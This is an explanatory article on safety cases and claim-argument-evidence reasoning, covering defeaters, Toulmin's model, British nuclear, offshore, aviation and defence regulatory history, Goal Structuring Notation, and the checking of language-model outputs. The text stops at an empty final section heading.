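# Safety cases and claim-argument-evidence records: from safety-critical engineering to the checking of LLM outputs

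## What a safety case is and what its claims, arguments and evidence do

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to explain to a regulator and to themselves why they think the system will not cause unacceptable harm. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is the same kind of argument made for any property, such as security or reliability. Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, using Goal Structuring Notation or Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. More recently, researchers have proposed similarly structured records for single answers from AI language models, so that a person or a program can check each statement against whatever supports it.

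### Acceptably safe, for a stated use and environment

Definitions of a safety case differ little between industries. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The British standards body BSI, in its entry *safety case* (2023), uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe". The extra word makes explicit what engineers already mean, since no system can be made absolutely safe. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes the aim as convincing someone that the system is safe enough compared with some notion of tolerable risk.

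Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In British military aviation, a named person makes that decision, usually a senior officer with the title of duty holder. The duty holder must confirm that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth, and that the remaining risk is tolerable given the purpose of the flying. The Military Aviation Authority expects the level of tolerable risk to vary with the task, and suggests that an unusually risky operation may need its own claim and argument.

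The stated use and environment matter because almost anything is dangerous if misused. Kelly invites the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. Two aircraft of the same type may carry different equipment, and flying with night-vision devices or refuelling in the air requires extra crew training, so a single claim that the type is safe for all operations everywhere would not be convincing. If owners record the equipment, operations and environment they assumed, they can later see when a new job falls outside the existing argument and work out what to add.

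The Military Aviation Authority reduces the content of a safety case to five questions: what the system is and where it will operate, what could go wrong, how bad it could be, what has been or could be done about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway. The answers usually run to many documents, which a shorter safety case report summarises. Kelly warns that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case, with all the expected headings filled in, and still have no safety case because the document contains no convincing argument.

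### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Suppose a joiner puts up a shelf and tells the owner that it will safely carry 30 kilograms of books. That statement is the claim. The evidence is the joiner's note of a test in which 45 kilograms of sandbags sat on the shelf for a day and neither the board nor the brackets moved. The argument is the reason the test should count as support for the claim: a shelf that holds one and a half times its intended load for a day will hold that load in ordinary use.

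Suppose the owner's brother believes everything in the note but still rejects the claim. He points out that chipboard bends slowly under a steady weight, so a day is too short to show what five years of books will do. He and the joiner agree about the evidence but disagree about the argument. Another day of testing with sandbags would not settle the disagreement, but figures on how fast this kind of board sags might.

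*A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) includes this separation in its assessment method. The assessor asks whether the premises are acceptable and, separately, whether the reasoning is, since either can be acceptable without the other.

A claim is a true-or-false statement that the safety case sets out to support. Holloway and Wasson note that "Testing must reveal no errors" is an instruction, while "Testing reveals no errors" can serve as a claim. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, has a stricter definition. It requires a claim to concern an unambiguously defined property and to limit the property's value, the uncertainty about that value, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "The shelf is strong" would fail this test, but "The shelf will carry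 30 kilograms on this wall for ten years with less than five millimetres of sag" would come much closer to passing. A claim is still true or false when it states a probability, for instance that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it should act.

Evidence is an item that someone can inspect, such as a test result, a log line or a source passage, offered in support of a claim. People tend to go straight from what such an item is to what it means, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, ask engineers to state the two as separate claims. In their software example, the lower claim is that testing reached a certain level of coverage (how thoroughly the tests exercised the code) and found no faults. The upper claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Similarly, "the shelf held 45 kilograms for a day" reports a measurement,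 and "the shelf is strong enough for the books" is an interpretation of it, which the brother disputes.

The argument is the reason why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to accept the claim. Engineers often leave it out. Kelly, drawing on his own experience as a reviewer and on conversations with others, describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis but so little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives that the reader has to guess. He calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained". The Military Aviation Authority compares this to a courtroom, where the defence lawyer has to explain what the exhibits show because a jury will not acquit on a pile of exhibits alone. The comparison is inexact because an aircraft is not presumed safe in the way a defendant is presumed innocent.

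### Sub-claims, side-claims and defeaters

Real safety cases stack many such steps on top of each other. In a worked example from the Authority's manual, the claim is that aircrew are competent for their tasks. The argument is that they have the right qualifications, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are periodically assessed. Each of these becomes a sub-claim with its own argument and evidence. For the sub-claim about staying in practice, the evidence includes flying orders that set the minimum, proof that supervisors check logbooks every month, and proof that the squadron's tracking tool is accurate. A safety case keeps dividing claims into sub-claims until evidence of this kind can support each one directly.

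Sub-claims can all be true and still fail to establish the larger claim they support. For example, someone might argue that a pilot is competent because the pilot is qualified, well practised and recently assessed. The pilot could still be exhausted, which undermines the argument only if "competent" includes being fit to fly on the day. A side-claim justifies the step from the sub-claims to the larger claim. Here, the side-claim would be that qualification, practice and assessment together cover everything competence requires.

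*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a software example. A team claims that its testing process is sound because its test procedure and its means of judging the results are sound, and the software under test is the software that will go into service. The side-claim is that nothing else could spoil the testing, and it needs evidence like any other claim. With an adequate side-claim, the step from the sub-claims to the larger claim is deductive, which means that the larger claim must be true if the sub-claims and side-claim are true. Without one, the step is inductive, which means that the sub-claims make the larger claim likely but not certain.

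A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from one to the other. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has a name for each target:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. A growing crack in one of the shelf's brackets would do this.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The joiner's scales might have read high, so that the sandbags weighed far less than 45 kilograms.
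- An *undercutting* defeater leaves both alone and attacks the reasoning, as the brother's point about slow bending does.

Usage of "undercutting" varies. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to any case where the evidence is inadequate for its claim. In their example, engineers cite extensive validation to show that a test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test result is correct) is sound, and a critic points out that the validation used the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the evidence doesn't cover the changed ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting such doubts, includes among its examples this kind of mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim, unsupported inference steps, and known limitations of the evaluation method.

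Defeaters can themselves fail. The Working Group gives the example of a team that claims to have identified all threats to a system and keeps them in a register. A critic produces a threat that is missing from the register. The team replies that the threat could not realistically arise in the system's operating environment, and gives a description of that environment as evidence. The original claim survives, although strictly it now covers only realistic threats. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, likens defeaters to hazards, in that reviewers can search an argument for ways it could be wrong, just as engineers search a system for ways it could cause harm.

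### Toulmin's model of argument

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out to describe how people argue outside formal logic. Unlike a valid logical argument with true premises, an everyday argument seldom guarantees its conclusion. In one of Toulmin's examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Petersen is a Swede, so Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The conclusion is reasonable but could still be false, which is why it includes the qualifier "almost certainly".

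Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a city's debate over bike lanes, and Rushby relates them to the parts of an assurance case. The table combines the bike-lane example with Rushby's comparison.

| Toulmin's part | What it does | Example from Vink and colleagues | Nearest part of a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion at stake | The city should add protected bike lanes | Claim |
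| Grounds | The facts offered for it | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries | Evidence, or a lower claim with support of its own |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the facts relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces crash risk for cyclists | Argument |
| Backing | Support for the rule | Transport safety studies and design guidelines | Additional support for the argument |
| Qualifier | A limit on strength or scope | Especially on busy urban corridors | Rarely a separate part; the stated use and environment limit the scope |
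| Rebuttal | Conditions under which the claim may fail | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access | An assumption in reverse; a possible defeater |

The warrant is the part people most often leave unstated, and it is what the joiner and the brother disagree about. A resident could likewise accept the injury figures but doubt that the lanes explain them, perhaps because the city put its first lanes on quiet streets.

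The pioneers of safety cases drew on Toulmin knowingly, because they did not think they could be certain about safety. Rushby regards this influence as unfortunate. He argues that Toulmin's approach suits ethics or aesthetics, where people may not share any premises. In engineering, the doubts are about the world, such as how a material behaves or whether a list of hazards is complete, and are no reason to loosen the logic. He supports this with an argument about inductive steps, in which sub-claims p₁ to pₙ suggest a claim c without implying it. There must be a missing assumption a that, together with the sub-claims, implies c; if nobody can imagine one, the step is a bad one. Engineers who know what a is should write it into the case, and those who don't know cannot tell how large the gap is.

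Rushby discusses an objection from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, provided that nothing rigid encases it, that nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. If even a physical law has an endless list of provisos, no engineer can write down every assumption, and every step is inductive. Rushby grants that nobody is omniscient but asks what anyone gains by relabelling the steps as inductive. The disagreement makes less difference in practice than it might seem to. The brother's objection amounts to a missing assumption, that the board will not sag much over the years. Under either view, the joiner does better to write that assumption down where a critic can find it.

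Rushby cites little evidence on whether Toulmin's scheme helps people judge arguments. Adelman and colleagues asked people to use the scheme to judge whether the arguments in two invented magazine articles were sound, and the results were inconclusive.

### Text from a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries and reports on request. Its output is hard to check partly because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Asking the model why it wrote something only produces more text that needs checking. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* adds that because people cannot explain how an AI system arrives at its outputs, it is difficult to trace those outputs and to hold anyone accountable.

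Vink and colleagues also point out that the structure of an argument is hard to see in a conversation with an LLM. They describe a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to reconcile statutes, earlier rulings, expert reports and new evidence, and must then track by hand how each new item changes the case. In the joiner's example, an LLM might answer confidently that the shelf will hold the books because it passed a load test. That answer gives the claim and the evidence but omits the rule connecting them, which is the only part in dispute.

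A claim-argument-evidence (CAE) record sets out these parts for one model output: the claims it contains, the evidence for each, and the argument linking them. It differs from a safety case mainly in scope. A safety case covers a system over its whole use, such as every flight that an aircraft type makes in its stated role. A CAE record covers one output in the context of a particular question, the sources available, and the date. Neither can replace the other. Even if an excellent safety case shows that a model answers correctly 99 times in 100, a given answer may be the wrong one. A CAE record that supports one answer is also very little evidence that later answers will be correct.

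## How nuclear, offshore, defence and aviation safety came to rely on safety cases

Early industrial safety law was mostly prescriptive, meaning that it specified exactly what owners had to build, fit or do. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery, in north-east England, and blocked the mine's only shaft. As Rushby recounts in a history of safety regulation, 204 miners suffocated, and Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, which an inspector could check by counting them.

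Prescriptive rules could work well. In Britain, boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade 1866–1875 to 317 in 1886–1895, and deaths from 636 to 185, even though factories were running boilers at much higher pressures. Contemporaries credited better design and operation, and details such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. But lawmakers usually wrote such rules after an accident, for equipment they already understood, so the rules offered little protection against new hazards.

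In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended goal-setting regulation. A goal-setting law states what the owner must achieve, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and lets the owner decide how. Robens also argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put both ideas into law. Under such a law, someone has to explain why the chosen precautions are enough, and a safety case is one way to do that.

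### Nuclear sites after the Windscale fire

The nuclear industry began moving towards safety cases before Robens. On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out in the core of a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, and over two days it released significant amounts of radioactive material. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran the site, announced an inquiry under Sir William Penney five days later. Penney's committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits between 17 and 25 October, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

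The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons on 8 November 1957 that Sir Alexander Fleck would lead further work on the accident's technical lessons and on the Authority's organisation. In the same statement, recorded in Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, he said that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations then under construction. The government nevertheless decided to regulate those stations, and by July 1958 it was preparing legislation on licensing and inspection, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1958).

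Reginald Maudling introduced the bill in the Commons on 9 February 1959. It would require a licence to build or operate a reactor and create an inspectorate to advise the minister who granted it. Licence conditions could differ from site to site and would cover everything from design to maintenance. In his opening speech (Hansard, 1959), Maudling described a serious accident as a very remote possibility and did not mention Windscale. The bill exempted the Atomic Energy Authority from licensing, on the ground that its staff knew more about reactors than anyone who might inspect them. The exemption covered Windscale, where the fire that prompted the new system had occurred. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, fuel processing came under the Act in 1970, and the Authority lost its exemption only in the 1990s.

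A licensing system does not by itself require anyone to present a safety argument before building. That practice came partly from a dispute at Hartlepool in the early 1970s. Inspectors stopped construction of the reactors because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the national utility paying for the work, feared more such demands late in construction. Its concern led to the pre-construction safety report, which let the Board and the inspectors argue about a design while it was still cheap to change. Rushby dates the industry's first design safety cases to the years after Windscale, so the main effect of Hartlepool was probably to move the argument earlier.

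Today the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. Condition 14, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), obliges the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases that "justify safety" from design through to decommissioning. Condition 15 adds periodic review, and condition 23 demands an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. In guidance to its inspectors published in June 2026, ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator describes what the licensee has to argue. The licensee must:

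- identify the significant faults and hazards, with their likelihoods and consequences;
- work out which safety functions the plant needs as a result, and show that its equipment and staff can deliver them;
- show that radiation exposures are within legal limits and that risks are as low as reasonably practicable;
- derive the operating limits, maintenance and training that the argument depends on.

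One of ONR's example claims is that the fuel will keep its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. ONR expects a clear trail from such claims through arguments to evidence, but it tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. Under a new expectation in the 2026 guidance, a licensee that uses artificial intelligence to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis should make clear where and how it did so, and should check that the material is fit for purpose.

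The content of a nuclear safety case changes over the life of the plant. At the early design stage it consists largely of intentions and principles, but an operating plant needs developed arguments and evidence. Periodic reviews began in the 1980s, after operators decided to run Britain's first generation of power reactors well beyond their expected life of 20 to 25 years. An argument made for a new reactor does little to show that one with decades of wear is safe. ONR now expects a review at least every ten years unless the licensee can justify a longer gap.

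### Piper Alpha and the operator's duty

An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British regulations required operators of hazardous onshore sites to submit safety reports. These regulations did not apply offshore. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), the authorities there applied one rigid set of regulations to all installations and enforced it by inspection.

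On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform run by Occidental. The explosion set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*, an entry in an industry group's accident records, lists the dead as 165 of the 226 people on board and two men on a rescue vessel. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990.

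John Wakeham, the energy secretary, summarised Cullen's findings to the Commons that afternoon (Hansard, 1990). Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and neither managers nor workers had adequate training for a major emergency. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the company over some of them, but it had paid too little attention to auditing how Occidental managed safety. One example was the permit-to-work system, under which a crew needs written authority before starting a maintenance job. The system had broken down in an earlier accident, for which a court fined the company, and the department identified possible failings in it as a factor in this disaster too.

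Members of Parliament disagreed about what was wrong with the inspections. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's criticism of them as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham told another member that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspection system in its own terms, but had looked at the matter more fundamentally. Dobson's criticism suggested a need for more and better inspectors, but Wakeham's reading suggested a different remedy, because even a good inspector sees mostly equipment on occasional visits, and the failures that mattered lay in the company's daily management.

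Cullen's first recommendation was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation. The case had to demonstrate that the operator had an adequate safety management system and had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people on board would have a temporary refuge and a means of escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Cullen also wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, though he expected some detailed rules to remain.

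*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explains why this duty fell on the operator. Barrell had to enforce it as head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over from the Department of Energy. He argued that only operators can develop and run an effective system for managing safety on their own installations. Preparing the case would take a great deal of effort from managers at every level, and Barrell saw that effort as one of the main justifications for the new regime because it would teach them about the risks of their own platform. If HSE had written the analysis, its staff would have gained that knowledge instead of the operator's managers.

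Barrell also distinguished the new cases from the onshore reports of 1984. An onshore operator had to give the regulator certain information, while an offshore operator bore the burden of demonstrating that its arrangements were adequate and that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Barrell thought formal acceptance followed from this, because it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then give no verdict on it.

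The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in UK waters without an accepted safety case. HSE estimated in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that compliance would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995.

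Reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, according to Rushby, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to safety cases. Researchers commissioned by HSE interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Besides requiring safety cases, the authorities had strengthened inspection. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year.

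Goal-setting did not stay free of prescription either. The managers worried most often that the new regime would drift back towards detailed rules, mainly because of the supporting regulations and codes of practice. Two consultants, Thompson and Taylor (2018), later counted 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*. The number of schedules, which specify what a safety case must contain, had grown from 8 to 14.

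### Aviation: certified software and argued airspace

Civil aviation kept a more prescriptive approach for onboard software. American rules for airliners require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. For software, which these rules do not mention, the Federal Aviation Administration accepts compliance with DO-178C, a guideline published in 2011 by RTCA, an advisory body of aviation volunteers. DO-178C contains 71 objectives for the most critical software. It lets developers choose many of their techniques, but prescribes the reviews, tests and documents they must produce.

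Rushby examines one small part of DO-178C to show what such a list leaves implicit. Engineers derive the high-level requirements for an aircraft system's software from the requirements for the whole system. DO-178C lists seven objectives for reviewing these software requirements. Rushby infers that the claim behind the objectives is that the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Two of the objectives support this claim directly, by requiring that the software requirements correctly include everything in the system requirements and add nothing extraneous. The purpose of the other five is less obvious. One is that the software requirements should be verifiable, and Rushby suggests that it is there to increase confidence that reviewers can properly compare the two sets of requirements. DO-178C does not explain the objective's purpose, so his suggestion cannot be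 checked against the standard.

That omission has caused practical trouble since at least the 1980s. Johnson, in a history of the guideline quoted by Rushby, reports that users of an earlier version, DO-178A, generally did not understand why its requirements existed. The next version, DO-178B, allowed developers to use an alternative method if they could give a rationale showing that it met the system's safety objectives. But the committee had given no explicit rationale for its standard methods, so developers had no model to follow and no clear way to show that a new method did the same job. DO-178C now mentions an assurance case as one way to present the rationale for an alternative method.

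There is a good argument for leaving the guideline alone. When Rushby wrote in 2015, no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, as distinct from software that correctly carried out faulty requirements. A large community of experts also examines a shared guideline, whereas perhaps only the developer and the regulator will ever read a safety case written for one system. For this reason, Rushby recommends that committees write future guidelines as templates for assurance cases, which developers would then adapt. He also points out that a good safety record does not show why the guideline works. Engineers who do not know which objectives make it effective cannot tell which ones they can safely change for a new kind of aircraft or programming technique.

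Before 2002, controllers over most of Europe kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, because pressure altimeters become less accurate with height. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, planned to reduce this separation to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which would create six extra cruising levels. The safety of the change depended on the altimeters of thousands of aircraft, the training of pilots and controllers, and the preparations of dozens of national authorities, so no list of software objectives or manufacturer's certificate could cover it.

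Eurocontrol therefore produced an explicit safety case in 2001, before the change took effect in January 2002. In it, Eurocontrol argued that its safety requirements were complete, that the new separation met them in principle, that the participating states would implement it properly, and that the changeover itself would not endanger traffic. The target was at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation, or one in 200 million hours. A trial period could not confirm a rate that low, so Eurocontrol had to estimate the risk from a mathematical model of collisions and measurements of how accurately aircraft held their height. It also had to argue that the model was sound and that the measured aircraft were representative of the rest.

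### From long prose to structured arguments

Most early safety cases were long prose documents. A nuclear case was essentially a narrative about the design and the reasons for it. These narratives became harder to write and follow as designs grew more complex. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers working on the safety case found they had no good way to fit computers into it. According to Rushby, they responded with the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

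This made the argument compulsory but not easy to find. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they had invariably needed to annotate and cross-reference the text of industrial safety cases to extract the argument. It was often convincing, but "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". A reviewer in that position may overlook a gap, or fill it with an assumption that the plant's owner never made.

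During the 1990s, engineers came to expect the argument in a safety case to have a visible structure of claims, sub-claims and evidence. Some developed diagram notations to show this structure, including Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York.

Safety cases continued to be written as long prose. Thompson and Taylor describe offshore safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, with well over 100 pages on the safety management system alone. They blame the length on the expectation that the document should be self-contained, which leads each of the regulator's specialists to look for full technical detail in it. They also question whether legally required information on lavatories, windows and rest rooms belongs in a document about major hazards. They propose a full version for the regulator and a "light" version for the workforce. Their account draws on their experience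 as consultants, not a survey, but HSE's researchers had already found widespread complaints about paperwork in 1995. A diagram could show readers which parts of the technical detail the main claim depends on, though it would not remove that detail.

### The defence standards and the Tornado safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence took about fifteen years to move from prescribing methods to asking for safety arguments. In 1991 it issued interim versions of two Defence Standards. Standard 00-55 required contractors to specify safety-critical software in mathematical notation and prove that the design met the specification. Standard 00-56 covered hazard analysis for computer-based equipment. The second issues of 00-56 (1996) and 00-55 (1997) still prescribed many methods but also required safety cases, including one specifically for the software.

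Issue 3 of 00-56, published in December 2004, replaced both standards and removed most of the prescribed methods. Contractors could choose their own techniques but had to justify the choice in a structured argument supported by evidence. Issue 4 kept this approach in 2007, and the Ministry later revived 00-55 as a separate standard for software and other programmable parts. The new approach made reviewing harder, because deciding whether a set of tests and analyses is good enough takes more judgement than checking that a contractor has supplied a required proof. Rushby criticises safety standards for offering little guidance on how to make that judgement.

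Structured arguments were in use for British military aircraft before Issue 3 appeared. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (February 2004) covers a combat jet then in service with the Royal Air Force. Its Annexes B and C contain two large GSN diagrams of the argument, and Annex A explains how to read them. GSN calls a claim a "goal" and an item of evidence a "solution". The table shows the small teaching example from Annex A.

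| Part of the diagram | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 0 | The subsystem architecture is safe and suitable |
| Strategy | Consider the design and the safety arguments separately |
| Goal 1 | The design is appropriate |
| Context for Goal 1 | "Appropriate = ?", marked as needing further development |
| Assumption for Goal 1 | The specification is correct |
| Solution for Goal 1 | Preliminary and critical design reviews |
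| Goal 2 | The safety arguments are sound, marked as lacking credible support |

The example deliberately has two visible gaps. Nobody has yet defined "appropriate", and nothing supports Goal 2. A reviewer could easily miss either gap in several hundred pages of prose. The assumption also matters, because a design could pass both reviews and still be dangerous if the specification was wrong. Rushby notes the same weakness in the record of airliner software.

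In the full diagrams, the number of each goal shows its place in the argument. Goal 112 is the second sub-goal of Goal 11, which is the first sub-goal of Goal 1, so someone who doubts a low-level claim can find every higher claim that depends on it. The diagram does not show whether the support is any good. "Design reviews" in the solution box shows only where to look, and a reviewer still has to read what the reviews found. The Ministry learned how much this matters after it lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and its crew in September 2006, despite having a safety case for the type.

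## Goal Structuring Notation and the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Tornado engineers used for their diagrams, grew out of research at the University of York in the early 1990s. The researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's model of argument, which covers only one step of reasoning at a time, directly to industrial safety cases. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, they changed their approach because engineers in industry wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail.

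The York researchers found a suitable hierarchy in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do. Methods such as KAOS, which Axel van Lamsweerde and others were developing at the time, split a broad goal for the system into narrower ones. The researchers combined this hierarchy with Toulmin's ideas, which is why GSN calls a claim a "goal". The name can mislead newcomers, because a GSN goal is something the author asserts to be true, not something the author hopes to achieve.

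Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other companies tried the notation with promising results, but they used it inconsistently because nobody had published a full definition. Tim Kelly, who came to York as a research student in 1994, provided one in his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), along with a step-by-step method. (The current GSN standard misprints the thesis date as 1988.) Kelly and Rob Weaver presented GSN to a wider audience of computer scientists at a workshop in 2004. Their paper defines GSN as a graphical notation that explicitly represents the requirements, claims, evidence and context of a safety argument, and the relationships between them. *Goal Structuring Notation Arguments*, a help page for a NASA software tool, takes its definition from that paper.

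Between 2007 and 2011, users from industry and universities agreed on a community standard, and they issued it in November 2011. A second version followed in January 2018, with clarifications and minor corrections. The third, in May 2021, added more substantial features, including ways to record a challenge to a claim and to attach a separate argument about how much confidence to place in a step.

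By 2013 engineers had used GSN for air traffic control, medical devices, the driverless pods at Heathrow Airport and the historic aircraft of the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight. Adelard, a London consultancy that sells software for drawing the diagrams, reported that 75 per cent of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. These details come from an account the university wrote to demonstrate the impact of its research. The account is good evidence that GSN was widely used but weaker evidence that it improved safety.

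### Symbols and links

A GSN diagram has six main kinds of element and a marker for unfinished parts. The table follows the definitions in the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, written as a full sentence | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
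| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a reference to a document, that fixes what a goal or strategy is about | All identified system hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The list of credible hazards is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | The relevant standard permits this approach |
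| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | No text; it shows that the author has not developed this line of argument | A goal with nothing beneath it yet |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A *SupportedBy* link has a solid arrowhead and runs down from a goal to the strategy, goal or solution that supports it, or from a strategy to a goal. An *InContextOf* link has a hollow arrowhead and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. An author may not link a strategy directly to a solution, because evidence has to support a claim and a strategy is not a claim.

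One element can have several parents, so a single test report may support goals in different parts of the diagram. Loops are forbidden because a goal in a loop would help to support itself. Such circular reasoning is easy to miss in a long prose document, but software can find it automatically in a diagram.

Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to. If the top goal concerns one factory, the author need not mention the factory again. A reader who starts with a goal on the tenth page therefore has to trace its ancestors to learn the conditions under which it holds. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so an author who needs it elsewhere must repeat it or link to it again.

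A goal should contain exactly one claim. SCSC warns against the "essay in the box", in which an author packs a summary of the argument into a single goal or strategy. Such a box usually contains several claims, and a reader cannot tell which of them the evidence below is meant to support. Strategies only explain the argument, so the author should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without breaking the chain of claims.

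### Kelly's six steps

Kelly's method builds the diagram from the top down. SCSC illustrates it with a fictional industrial press at a factory called the CCC Whatford Plant.

1. **State the goal.** The author writes that the press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant. Starting with a more detailed claim would leave the reader unsure what larger purpose it serves.
2. **Define the basis of the goal.** Context boxes refer to the documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant. The author leaves "acceptably safe" undefined here, because the argument beneath will give it a meaning.
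3. **Choose a strategy.** The author asks what would convince the reader and settles on two lines of argument. One deals with each identified operating hazard, and the other shows that the press complies with all applicable safety standards and regulations.
4. **Define the basis of the strategy.** Each line of argument needs a reference to the list it covers, either of hazards or of standards. The author adds a justification if the reader might question the approach, and an assumption if the approach depends on one.
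5. **Elaborate the strategy.** The author writes one goal for each item on the lists. The hazards are that the plunger traps the operator's hands, that the drive machinery traps the hands, and that the drive machinery traps the upper body. Each new goal sends the author back to the first step.
6. **Identify the solution.** Once a goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly, the author cites the evidence and that branch ends.

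For the hazard of hands in the drive machinery, one sub-goal is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts. A claim that the design "provides adequate protection features" supports this sub-goal, and an inspection report is the evidence for that claim. Another sub-goal is that the press stops safely if anyone tampers with the cage, but the example leaves this one for further explanation.

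That last claim doesn't quite follow SCSC's advice that the goal directly above a solution should state exactly what the evidence shows. An inspector can report that a cage was in place around all three parts on a certain day. Whether the cage is adequate is a further judgement that depends on factors such as the size of the gaps and the reach of an operator's arm. SCSC also recommends citing the relevant section of a report instead of the whole document, which would make such a mismatch easier to spot.

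Authors often get most of the way down a branch before discovering that the evidence they need does not exist or covers less than the claim. If they cannot find more, they have to weaken the lowest claim to fit the evidence they have. They then have to check every claim above it that depends on it, and may have to weaken those too.

Engineers sometimes have to work from the evidence up, for example when a project has produced years of test reports without an argument to connect them. SCSC adapts Kelly's steps for this. The engineer takes a piece of evidence, writes down what it shows, and looks for a higher claim it could help to support. In SCSC's example, a fault tree analysis puts the rate of a hazardous failure at one in 100,000 per hour. The engineer infers that the system meets its failure-rate requirement, then checks back down the structure and finds that the argument also needs evidence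 that the analysts were competent and that no common cause could defeat several protections at once.

Working upwards takes more skill, and SCSC recommends it only to people with experience of GSN. One danger is that the evidence determines the claims. Nobody wrote the old test reports to show that the system was safe, so a structure that uses all of them may still omit something that safety requires.

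### A control system from top goal to evidence

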